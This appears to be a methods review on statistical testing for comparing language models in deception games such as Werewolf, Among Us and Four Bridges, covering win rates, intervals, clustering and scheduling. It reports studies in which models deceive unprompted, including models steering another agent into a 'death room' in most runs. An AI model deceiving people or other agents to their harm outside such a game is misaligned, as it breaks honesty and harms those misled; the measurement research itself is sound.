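# Statistical Tests for Comparing Language Models on Deception Games

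## Deception games, the data they produce and the statistical ideas needed

A social deduction game is a game in which some players hide their role or knowledge and the others try to find them out. Werewolf is the classic example. Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff devised in 1986, is essentially the same game, and Among Us is a video game with a similar contest set on a spaceship. Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games against each other. Each game ends with a winner, so nobody has to grade the play subjectively. Most designers of these tests also assume that a player on the hidden side can hardly win without misleading somebody.

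Researchers use deception games to compare language models, for example to claim that one model wins more often than another as a werewolf, or lies in a larger share of its statements. Whether a given set of games supports such a claim is a statistical question that depends on the data the games produce.

### One game of Werewolf

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, hosts an eight-player version, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives its full rules. Software deals the roles at random: two werewolves, one seer, one doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves learn each other's identities. The other six players form the village side and know only their own roles.

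The game starts at night. The doctor names one player to protect, but cannot choose themselves or the player they protected the night before. The seer names one player and learns that player's role. The two werewolves then vote in turn on a victim, with the second seeing the first one's vote, and nobody dies if they disagree. In the morning, a moderator program announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors debate in a fixed rotation, with at most two speeches each, and then vote one after another on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves and the program reveals their role, but nobody leaves if the vote is tied. The cycle then repeats from the night phase. The village wins once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as remaining villagers.

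Suppose every night attack succeeds and every vote exiles somebody. Eight players become seven after the first night, six after the first vote, then five, four and three. The village can still win after one wrong exile, whichever vote it happens in, but not after two.

The software logs each vote, message and use of a night ability, along with who could see it. A three-day game like the one just described produces 15 exile votes and up to 30 speeches, but only one winner.

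A model's *win rate* is the share of its games in a stated role, against stated opponents, that its side wins. A *deception score* is any measure of deceptive behaviour other than winning. It can be calculated from the speeches, but only after a *judge*, either a language model or a person, has labelled them as deceptive or honest. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use no judges and rank models only on game results. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) used the same roster of eight but made the players the judges. After each statement, the speaker marked it as deceptive or honest, and every other player gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The speakers' own labels separated the sides poorly. Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and villagers marked 107 of their 150 (71%).

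*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) measures deception over whole games. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo read Mafia transcripts with the roles removed and guess the two mafiosi, and they took a wrong guess as a sign of good deception. A player's role is a poor substitute for a label showing whether a statement is deceptive. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the language of wolves and villagers in Chinese Werewolf, points out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken.

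Win rates are no substitute for measuring deception either. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) is a thesis built on Among Us, a game in which the hidden killer is called the impostor. Mirakhor asked the players before and after each discussion how likely they thought each of the others was to be the impostor. When models played against copies of themselves, the impostors won about a quarter of the games. Yet in all 21 models, the average impostor was under more suspicion after a discussion than before it. Mirakhor attributes the wins to efficient killing and survival, so ranking these models by impostor win rate would not have ranked them by deceit.

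### Games without a deceiver role

Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us all assign a *deceiver role*, which here means any role that gains from misleading others. Lying is a proper part of playing that role, so these games can measure how well a model deceives when deception is its job. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would deceive when nothing in its instructions calls for it.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game for the second question. Four agents face four rooms, three with food and one "death room". The software reveals the death room to one of them, the informed agent, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room. An agent alone with food scores 2 points, two agents sharing score 1 each, three or more sharing score nothing, and an agent in the death room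 loses 1 point. Because there are only three food rooms for four agents, the informed agent has some reason to let another enter the death room. But the rules do not require it to lie, and it can also score the full 2 points by warning everyone and then claiming a food room alone.

The informed agent's behavior matters more here than who scores most. Three judge models label each message without knowing the agents' roles or which room is the death room. Fixed rules then combine each judge's labels with the facts of the game to assign the run a category, and the majority category is used. Casey and colleagues classed 73% of all runs as deceptive, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their broad definition of deception includes a category for agents that stay silent or go along with a plan that sends another agent to the death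 room. This category accounts for 69% of Grok 4.6's runs, so excluding it would lower that model's rate to 31%. Claude Opus 5's rate would barely change, because it proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

### The statistical vocabulary, on twenty games

Suppose a model plays both werewolves in 20 games against the same village players and wins 12, or 60%. Is it a better werewolf than usual?

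That depends on the usual win rate, and 50% is a bad guess for it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several sets of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the rules they finally adopted. In Mirakhor's self-play games, impostors won 6.5% of games with one impostor and four crewmates, and 54.4% with two impostors and four crewmates. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline for that role in that version of the game. The example uses the werewolves' share of wins under the adopted Game Arena rules, 43.3%, as its baseline and treats it as exact, although it has a margin of error of about 4 points.

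The *null hypothesis* is the claim of no difference that a test sets out to challenge: here, that the model's true win rate as a werewolf is 43.3%. If so, and if the games are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ wins in 20 games is

$$P(k)=\binom{20}{k}\,0.433^{k}\,0.567^{20-k}.$$

The expected number of wins is 8.66. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as far from the expected number as the one observed. The observed 12 wins are 3.34 above the expected number, so the p-value includes the probabilities of 12 or more wins (0.101) and 5 or fewer (0.074), which add up to 0.175. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

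An *effect size* measures how big the difference is, in units a reader can interpret. The model won 16.7 percentage points more often than the baseline. Its odds of winning were 1.5 (12 wins to 8 losses) against 0.76 for the baseline, an odds ratio of about 2. Neither effect size depends on the number of games, but the p-value depends on it strongly. With 120 wins in 200 games, the effect would be the same and the p-value would be below 0.0001.

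A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true win rate. For 12 wins in 20 games, the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. Here 95% means that if many researchers each played 20 games and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true win rate. To say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in a particular range, one needs a *credible interval* instead, which starts from a prior distribution (what one believed about the win rate before the games) and updates it with the results. A prior that treats every win rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 95% credible interval from 38% to 78%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval. The two can differ more with a strong prior or very few games.

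The *coverage* of a method is how often its intervals contain the true value in practice, and for some 95% intervals it is below 95%. Most introductory textbooks give the interval as $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of games. If a model truly deceives in 95% of its runs, it will deceive in all of 20 runs about 36% of the time. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true value, so its coverage in this case is about 64%. Such results do occur in practice. Three of the models that Casey and colleagues tested deceived in all 49 of their runs. The researchers used Wilson intervals, which put the lower bound for those models at 93%.

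*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. Suppose the model's true werewolf win rate is 60%. With 20 games, the test is significant only if the model wins at least 14 or at most 4. This happens 25% of the time, so three out of four such studies would miss an advantage of nearly 17 points.

A p-value above 0.05 therefore does not show that two models are equally good. The confidence interval here includes both no advantage and an advantage of 35 points. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. With the flat prior above, the same 20 games that gave p = 0.175 give a probability of about 93% that the model's true rate exceeds the baseline.

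Some published work treats a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in a game modelled on Among Us and compared the wins of smaller and larger versions of the same models. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired differences, gave p = 0.991, and they concluded that larger models have no persuasion advantage. That p-value means the data held almost no evidence of a difference, but only an interval for the difference would show how large an advantage the games could rule out. Cui and colleagues are more careful, writing that their own non-significant comparisons "do not establish equivalence between roles".

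### How many games recent comparisons rest on

In *Werewolf Arena*, an early tournament, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) had each pair of models play only ten games, five with each model as the werewolves. Five games cannot produce a significant result against a baseline of 50% in a two-sided test, since even five wins out of five give p = 0.0625. The researchers acknowledged that the number of games limited statistical significance, and relied on close reading of the logs instead. Later studies are larger, by varying amounts.

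| Study | Game | Size | What stands behind one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | Mafia | 35 model games, 28 human games | 35 games (GPT-4o only) |
| Casey and colleagues | Four Bridges | 392 baseline runs, 8 models | 49 runs as the informed agent |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Werewolf, 8 players | 100 games | results by role, not by model |
| Cui and colleagues | Werewolf, 12 players | 150 games, 12 models | 50 wolf-side seats, if spread evenly |
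| Idziejczak and colleagues | Among Us type, 5 players | 640 games, 8 models | 80 games as impostor |
| Mirakhor | Among Us, 5 to 7 players | 8,718 games, 21 models | 60 or 120 self-play games, plus games against other models |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Werewolf, 8 players | 31,472 games, 8 models | about 7,900 werewolf seats, if spread evenly |

Agarwal and colleagues report inconsistent statement counts. They state that they ran 100 games with an average of 32.4 statements each, which would make 3,240 statements, but their abstract gives 7,320, and their counts by role add up to 324, which fits ten games. If the figures by role do come from ten games, their standard errors should be about three times as large as they would be with 100 games.

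The first problem is that there are few games, and even fewer for a particular model in a particular role and setting. Mirakhor's 8,718 games include only 15 self-play games for each commercial model in each configuration of players, fewer than the 20 games that gave a power of 25% in the example above. Game Arena is the exception in the table, with enough games for Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues to rate models separately in each role.

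The second problem is dependence within games. The calculations above assumed independent results, but statements made in one game are related because the speakers answer each other under one deal of the roles. Cui and colleagues have 5,404 utterances from 150 games, and they widen their standard errors to allow for this dependence. Kao and colleagues ran their detector on the transcript of each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on. Their average scores therefore cover 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, drawn from 35 and 28 games respectively. Players' results are also dependent, since two werewolves in one game win or lose together. A study that counts statements, transcripts or players as if each were a separate game overstates its sample size, and its error bars will usually be too short.

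## Deciding what is compared and what counts as one observation

The number of independent observations in a set of games depends on the question being asked, so the first step is to choose the question. A claim that one model is "more deceptive" than another can mean that it deceives more often, deceives more successfully, detects others' deception better, or wins more often. A model can rank near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another.

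### The four quantities

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measured all four in a five-player card game. At the start of each of three missions, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission, unless the cooperators correctly accuse one of them. The study measured a model's propensity to deceive by the share of missions in which it chose to defect, its skill by its success at sabotage, and its ability to detect deception by a score for its accusations. It summarized overall results with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill from who beat whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least of the 12 models, in 5% of its choices, but it was the most successful defector and had the highest rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in 80% of its choices and made the most accurate accusations, but it had the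 second-lowest rating.

Each quantity also needs a role, a set of opponents and a population of games. For Four Bridges, the game with one informed agent and a hidden death room, the deception rate of model A is

$$\theta_A=\Pr(\text{deceptive run}\mid \text{A informed, opponents from the other seven models, baseline prompt}).$$

Casey and colleagues balanced the schedule so that every informed model faced each of the other seven in 21 runs. Differences between the models' rates therefore cannot come from easier opponents. However, a ranking of these models holds only for the version of the game that produced it. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. Grok 4.6's rate stayed high, although it had been level with Claude Opus 5's without that information in the prompt.

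The definition of a deceptive run also changes the deception rate. Casey and colleagues put runs with both honest and deceptive behavior in a separate category. Such runs made up 24% of Claude Sonnet 5's total, so its rate is 59% by their rule and 84% if any deception makes a run deceptive. In WOLF, the eight-player Werewolf study, Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but the werewolves marked 76% of their own statements as deceptive. The two figures may have different denominators, and the researchers do not explain the gap.

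When models choose their own role, a measure of skill in that role can also depend mostly on a few settings. Olson and colleagues ran their game in ten settings, such as a hospital and an insurance company. The cooperation rates they give for each setting imply that Claude 3.7 probably defected fewer than a hundred times in all, and that more than 90% of those defections came from two settings, a fantasy quest and a criminal gang. Its lead as a defector therefore mostly reflects how it played in those two settings.

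Finally, a study may compare models alone or models together with their *scaffolds*, the software that builds prompts, keeps memory and passes on actions. AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's version of Among Us, offers impostors three ready-made lies at each meeting and rejects speeches that would reveal them as impostors. With this speech check on, 54.6% of the impostors' utterances contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% with it off, so a deception rate from this game describes the model and the scaffold together.

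*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this distinction matters in tests of agents on tasks such as programming and web navigation. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when a ranking would hold up under new conditions. The coefficient was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Nobody has published the same analysis for a deception game, but the problem is unlikely to be smaller where the scaffold suggests the lies.

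### Why winning is a poor stand-in for deceiving

Win rates are the easiest of the four quantities to collect, but they were a poor measure of deception in Four Bridges. Deception rates ranged from 6% to 100% across models, yet the informed agent ended alone in a food room, its best possible result, in 91% of all runs. That rate varied little between honest and deceptive behavior. The harm to the others was also nearly constant. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of runs, and in 81% of those where the informed agent named the death room outright, because the others often doubted the warning.

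How closely winning follows deception depends on the opponents. In the main experiment, win rate would have hardly followed deception at all. It would have followed deception closely in a separate experiment, in which Casey and colleagues made one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in steps by altering its internal activations while it played. As its deception rate fell from 86% to 0%, the share of runs in which it ended alone in a food room fell from 80% to 27%. Its opponents were three copies of Gemma 4 31B, which were less skeptical of warnings and quicker to act on them.

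Mirakhor set the two kinds of measure side by side in AmongUs-X. The belief-based measures rest on the suspicions, given as probabilities, that players reported before and after each discussion. Call crewmate $j$'s two answers about impostor $i$ $b_j^{\text{pre}}(i)$ and $b_j^{\text{post}}(i)$. The impostor's *deceptive efficacy* is the average fall in suspicion,

$$\Delta S_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{pre}}(i)-b_j^{\text{post}}(i)\right),$$

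where $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates who gave both answers. Detection uses the same answers but compares them with the true roles. Mirakhor takes the mean squared error of a player's probabilities, counting an impostor as 1 and a crewmate as 0, and reports one minus this error.

Mirakhor gave each of 20 models a rating for each role, based on the log odds of its win rate in games between different models. Crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with detection. Impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, and 0.47 with a measure that combines survival and kills. Mirakhor then refitted the ratings with TrueSkill and the Bradley–Terry model, which take account of who played whom. The correlation with deceptive efficacy was 0.17 with TrueSkill and 0.19 with Bradley–Terry. Mirakhor concludes that no rating based only on wins and losses can evaluate an impostor's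 deception.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The correlations are calculated across only 20 models, although the data come from 6,798 games, and a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.22 among 20 models runs from −0.25 to 0.60. The refits also cut the correlation between crewmate rating and detection from 0.81 to less than 0.5, so the contrast between the roles is less sharp than the first set of figures suggests. Killing crewmates is also one way to win, so the measure of survival and kills was bound to correlate somewhat with winning. Still, the impostor rating is no basis for ranking models by deceit, because its correlation with deceptive efficacy may be zero.

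In the self-play games, deceptive efficacy ranged from −0.167 to −0.005, meaning that for every model, discussion left impostors under more suspicion on average. These averages do not establish Mirakhor's inference that impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone. Suspicion may have fallen in some meetings, and the measure does not show how far it would have risen if the impostor had said nothing. When honest players share good evidence, an impostor whose lies keep suspicion from rising further has still deceived someone.

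Detection scores need a baseline as much as win rates do. In the games with four crewmates and two impostors, the average detection score was 0.749. A crewmate who gave each of the other five players a 40% chance of being an impostor would score 0.76 at the start, and one who switched to 50% after the first crewmate's death would score 0.75. So on average, the models did no better in these games than a player who knew only the number of impostors.

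*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us and also found that deception rarely improved win rates, though it increased under social pressure. Most of the deception was equivocation rather than outright lying. Technical failures can also decide games, so in the Mafia variant of *MINDGAMES* (2026), a benchmark of four games, a model's rank can reflect how robust it is to its opponents' failures as much as how well it plays.

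### Where dependence comes from

The next step after choosing the quantity is to find the *independent unit*, the smallest piece of data whose result doesn't help someone who knows the design predict the results of the others. This is usually a whole game, but it can be larger.

Statements within a game depend on each other, and WOLF's rules for taking turns strengthen the link. Players bid for the next turn with a number from 0 to 10, and ties tend to go to players whom the last speaker mentioned, so accusations and defenses come in runs. The scoring adds more dependence. After each statement, the software uses a listener's new suspicion score $s$ to update that listener's running suspicion $D$ of the speaker:

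$$D_{t+1}=0.7\,s+0.3\,D_t.$$

A listener's early suspicion therefore carries over into later values of $D$. Successive values would be correlated even if the statements were unrelated.

Teammates share a result, so 100 games give 100 results for the werewolf side, however many werewolves took part.

When two models play each other, each game counts as one observation, because one model's win is the other's loss. Suppose models A and B play 100 games, each as the werewolves in half of them, and A wins 60. Comparing A's 60 wins with the 50 expected if the models were equal gives p = 0.057. Comparing A's 60% with B's 40%, as if each model had played 100 separate games, wrongly counts every game twice and gives p = 0.005.

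Games against the same opponent are not independent. Mirakhor's 20 models could have formed 380 pairings, counting each pair twice because either model can play the impostors. They played 74 of these, with about 92 games per pairing. A model's games against one opponent mostly show how it does against that opponent, and are much less informative about opponents it never met. Later sections cover how to adjust ratings for this.

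Shared seeds and scenarios have a similar effect. A seed is the number that fixes a game's random choices, such as the deal of roles, and some deals favor the werewolves no matter who plays them. Scenarios can matter even more. In the game by Olson and colleagues, Gemma3-27B cooperated in 12% of its choices in the policing setting and 100% in the insurance setting, although the underlying rules were the same.

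The last source is failure of the service that runs a model. The Four Bridges software does not wait for slow models, so a model with a slow connection makes fewer decisions and delivers fewer messages. Casey and colleagues therefore accepted votes for an undisclosed 45 seconds after the deadline, but that does not restore lost discussion time. If a provider is slow for an hour, the delay affects every game it serves in that hour, and those games form a cluster. A researcher can check for this in a log of start times and errors.

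### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

A *cluster* is a group of observations that share a source of variation, such as all the statements in one game. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how much its members resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. It is 0 if statements from one game are no more alike than statements from different games, and 1 if all statements in a game are identical.

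The effect on an average follows in two steps. Take $m$ statements from one game, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each statement, and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. The variance would be $\sigma^2/m$ if the statements were independent, so clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect. The number of statements divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent statements that would give the same variance.

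Agarwal and colleagues report more than 7,200 statements from 100 games, or about 72 per game. They don't report an intraclass correlation (ICC), so any value used here is an assumption. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 71 × 0.05 = 4.55, and the 7,200 statements provide as much information as about 1,580 independent ones. The table repeats the calculation for other ICC values. Its last column gives the margin of error for a deception rate of 50%.

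| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective statements | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,200 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.01 | 1.71 | 4,210 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 4.55 | 1,580 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.20 | 15.2 | 474 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.50 | 36.5 | 197 | ±7.0 points |
| 1 | 72 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

Even an ICC as small as 0.05 doubles the margin of error, because each statement is correlated with the 71 others in its game. Longer games do little to help, because the effective number of statements cannot exceed the number of games divided by the ICC, here 100/0.05 = 2,000.

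WOLF reports conflicting statement counts, and the effective sample size depends on which is right. With 32.4 statements per game, the design effect is 2.57, so 3,240 statements provide about as much information as 1,260 independent ones. If there were only 324 statements from ten games, they would be equivalent to about 126. For its error bars, WOLF correctly treats each game as one observation and calculates standard errors across games, which requires no estimate of the ICC.

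Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC for other kinds of agent tests in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They had models answer the same questions up to 64 times each, and treated the attempts at one question as a cluster. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, where answers draw on several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. These values should not simply replace the 0.05, because repeated attempts at one question probably resemble each other more than different statements in one game do. But they show that a high ICC is common when the same task is repeated, as it is when researchers reuse a seed or a scenario.

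The same data can be used to check the formula. On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search was right in 22.7% of 3,392 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points. With 64 attempts per question and the measured ICC of 0.561, the design effect is 36.3. Multiplying the margin by the square root of the design effect, 6.0, gives ±8.5 points, which is close to the ±8.7 points that Mustahsan and colleagues report.

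One can also estimate an ICC for a deception game from published figures. In the ten settings used by Olson and colleagues, Gemma3-27B's cooperation rates have a variance of about 0.14 between settings, and its choices have an average variance of about 0.12 within a setting, so the ICC is about 0.54. The model played at least 30 games of three missions in each setting, making 900 or more choices in total. For estimating how often it cooperates across settings in general, these provide only about as much information as 18 independent choices. The same calculation gives an ICC of about 0.2 for Claude 3.7, which cooperated almost everywhere.

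The words "in general" matter because a researcher who only wants to know how often Gemma3-27B cooperates in these ten settings, weighted equally, has no uncertainty about which settings to include. Differences between settings then add nothing to the margin of error, and the only dependence left to account for is within each game. The independent unit therefore depends partly on how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

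If a claim reaches beyond the conditions tested, running more games under those same conditions soon stops helping. Hardy and colleagues found that even infinitely many new tasks would have raised the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty came from trying each model with only a few scaffolds. Mustahsan and colleagues make a similar point about how to divide a fixed number of attempts among questions. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between repeated attempts, 400 attempts spread over 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than the same 400 spread over ten.

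### Finding the unit in a new design

The following test needs no data, so a researcher can apply it before the first game.

1. Write down the quantity, including the opponents, scenarios and scaffolds that the claim should cover.
2. Take two of the smallest observations, such as two statements from one game, and imagine learning the result of one. If a person who knows the whole schedule would now change their forecast of the other, put both in one cluster.
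3. Repeat this with larger pieces: two players in one game, two games with the same seed, two games from the same hour, two games against the same opponent or in the same scenario. If the claim covers only the opponents and scenarios actually played, assume that the forecaster already knows how the model does on average against each opponent and in each scenario.
4. Stop when learning one result no longer changes the forecast of another. The pieces at that level are the independent units, and their number is the sample size.

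Suppose model A plays the werewolves in 200 games against a fixed set of village players, using 50 seeds four times each. Two speeches from the same game are not independent observations, and neither are the results of its two werewolves. Two games with the same seed are not independent either, because a win in one suggests that the deal favored the werewolves, which makes a win in the other more likely. Games with different seeds are independent, provided that the claim is only about these village players and that no outage affected a whole batch of games. The sample size is therefore 50, but it would be 200 if every game had its own seed.

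## Scheduling the games and deciding how many to play

A schedule sets who plays whom, in which role, on which seed and when. It should make two models' games alike in everything except the model, so that weaker opponents or luckier deals cannot explain a difference in results. Balancing the schedule removes this bias, but reducing random error requires more games, so the number of games is a separate decision.

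### Fixed or balanced opponents

The simplest schedule gives every model the same opponents. Casey and colleagues did this in their honesty experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, where all six versions of the model faced the same three copies of Gemma. This makes the comparison clean, but it holds only for games against Gemma. Researchers can also compare models tested at different times if the opponents stay the same. *MINDGAMES* provides a set of small open-weight agents for this purpose, chosen because they ranked high and caused few errors, and a fixed tournament schedule that balances the roles.

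The main Four Bridges experiment used balanced opponents instead, with four different models in each of the 392 runs per condition. Each model's 49 runs as the informed agent have 147 places for opponents, so each of the other seven models fills 21. The number of runs per informed model must be a multiple of seven for the total number of opponent places, three per run, to divide evenly among the seven opponents.

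Seven opponents can form 35 trios, but a researcher needs only seven of them to balance the pairs. If the opponents are numbered 1 to 7, the trios 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713 contain every pair exactly once. Using these trios for each of the eight informed models takes 56 runs, and seven such blocks take 392. A schedule that balances every pair of models can still favor certain trios of opponents.

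Every model faces nearly the same mixture of opponents, though Casey and colleagues call the mixture identical. No model faces itself, so any two models share only six of their seven opponents. Grok 4.6 meets GPT-5.6 Terra in 21 of its 49 runs, and Terra meets Grok in 21 of its own. If having Terra in the game instead of Grok made an informed agent 10 points more likely to deceive, Grok's rate would come out 4.3 points too high relative to Terra's. That would matter little for these two models, which are 94 points apart, but it would matter for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, which are 12 points apart. Comparing two models only on runs that include neither as an opponent removes the problem and leaves 28 runs for each.

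### Roles and seats

In eight-player Werewolf, a random deal makes a model a werewolf in 25 of 100 games on average, but the count can easily fall anywhere from 17 to 33. Villagers win more often than werewolves in Game Arena's self-play games, so under the adopted rules, a model with 33 werewolf games would have an overall win rate about 2 percentage points lower than an equally good model with 17. Under the standard rules, which favor the village more, the difference would be 7.5 points. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing each model's number of games in each role before dealing, and by reporting results for each role separately.

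Seats matter because players speak and vote in order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rotate the first speaker and the first voter each day, and in their chess matches each model plays 20 games with white and 20 with black against every opponent. The Four Bridges software instead shuffles the seats and the players' aliases, and names the rooms with random strings. Rotation equalizes conditions exactly rather than only on average, which helps when there are few games. Shuffling is more practical for aliases and room names because they have too many possible values to rotate through.

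*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) balanced both opponents and seats in strategy board games without dialogue. Twelve combinations of model and scaffold played ten games, with 48 three-player matches per game. Each combination played 12 matches per game, four in each seat. The top two, both GPT-5.6 Sol in different scaffolds, outranked 75.6% and 75.4% of their opponents. Even with 120 balanced matches each, the 95% interval for the difference between them ran from −8.6 to 9.3 points.

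### Matching games by seed

Two models can also play *matched games*, with the same seed, roles, seats and opponents. Zhang and colleagues tested three simple algorithms this way, running each through the same 60 matches. In another experiment, they crossed two models with two scaffolds and played four matches from each of 18 starting positions, for a total of 72. They correctly calculated their uncertainty by resampling positions.

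Game Arena's poker matches go further and cancel out the luck of the cards. For each pair of models, the software shuffles 100 sequences of 100 hands. The models play each sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, for 20,000 hands in all. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which model A outplays model B on a sequence, $L$ the advantage that the cards give to A's seat the first time, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ everything else that varies. A's two results are

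$$X_1=\delta+L+e_1,\qquad X_2=\delta-L+e_2,$$

and their average is $\delta+(e_1+e_2)/2$. The luck of the cards has disappeared. If the models had played two different sequences instead, $L$ would have added half its variance to the average.

The cancellation is not exact, because the value of the same cards depends on the betting. A pair of aces may win a few chips from a cautious opponent and a whole stack from a reckless one. Both models also see the history of the sequence, including the opponent's cards from every finished hand, and adapt to it. Once a bet differs between the two playings, their histories differ too, so the models face different decisions in later hands even though the cards match.

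Games with conversation diverge sooner. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated identical coding tasks and recorded where two attempts first differed. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at the fifth token (a token is the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step). Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero delayed this only to the 56th token. It also reduced the share of tasks solved from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher should therefore not lower the temperature to make matched games more alike, unless the question is how the model behaves at that temperature.

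What a seed does preserve in Werewolf is the deal: who is the seer, who speaks first, where the two werewolves sit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain from matching. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' true win rates on a given deal, and each plays once on each of $n$ deals, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{matched}}=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{unmatched}}-\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}.$$

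(In Miller's example of two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.5 and no other randomness, the reported reduction in variance is a third, but this formula gives a half.) In win-or-lose games the reduction is usually smaller. Suppose half of all deals give both models a 30% chance of winning and the other half give both a 70% chance. Matching then reduces the variance by only 16%, even though the deals differ greatly, because most of the randomness comes from the play. Still, matching requires no extra games, and one can analyze the results pair by pair.

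The Werewolf equivalent of duplicate poker is to play each deal twice, first with model A as the werewolves and model B as the village, then with the roles swapped. This balances the roles exactly and gives a simple test for stopping early, described below.

### Time and service conditions

Companies can change a hosted model, or the computers it runs on, without notice. Casey and colleagues accessed all their main models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. They write that they cannot guarantee a later replication under the same model names would use the same configuration. If all of model A's games are played on Monday and all of model B's on Tuesday, an overnight change looks like a difference between the models.

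Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, faced this problem when they had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Within each batch of runs, every machine ran every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not favor one of them. But they ran the smaller model a day before the larger model they compared it with. They found no sign of drift. The larger model's average score was the same in the first and second halves of its runs, and a small earlier experiment that ran both models at the same time had shown a similar gain. They conclude that a change in the service is unlikely to explain the gain, but they cannot rule it out.

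Interleaving the models avoids the problem. The researcher divides the schedule into blocks that each contain every model equally often in every role, shuffles the games within each block, and finishes one block before starting the next. In Four Bridges, the 56 runs described above would make one block. A few hours of poor service from a provider can still hurt one model's results, but a slow change affects all the models about equally. If the money runs out, the completed blocks are still balanced.

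### Games that fail or time out

Researchers should decide how to handle failed games before they know who was winning. Dropping these games usually distorts the comparison. If games tend to time out when the debate runs long, dropping them removes mostly close contests, and dropping a model's crashes hides a weakness that users would notice. In the flight-delay study, the larger model produced a valid program in 144 of 156 runs and the smaller one in 150 of 156. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka are right to report these success rates alongside the average quality of the valid programs.

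The rule for handling failures also affects what a game's result measures. In Game Arena, a chess model that makes four illegal attempts at a move loses the game. A poker model that makes two in a row is made to check, or to fold if it can't check. A Werewolf model whose replies the software repeatedly cannot read forfeits only that turn. Reliability therefore counts as part of skill in chess but mostly doesn't affect the result in Werewolf. In games with several players, one model's failures change everyone else's results, as happened in the Mafia variant of *MINDGAMES*.

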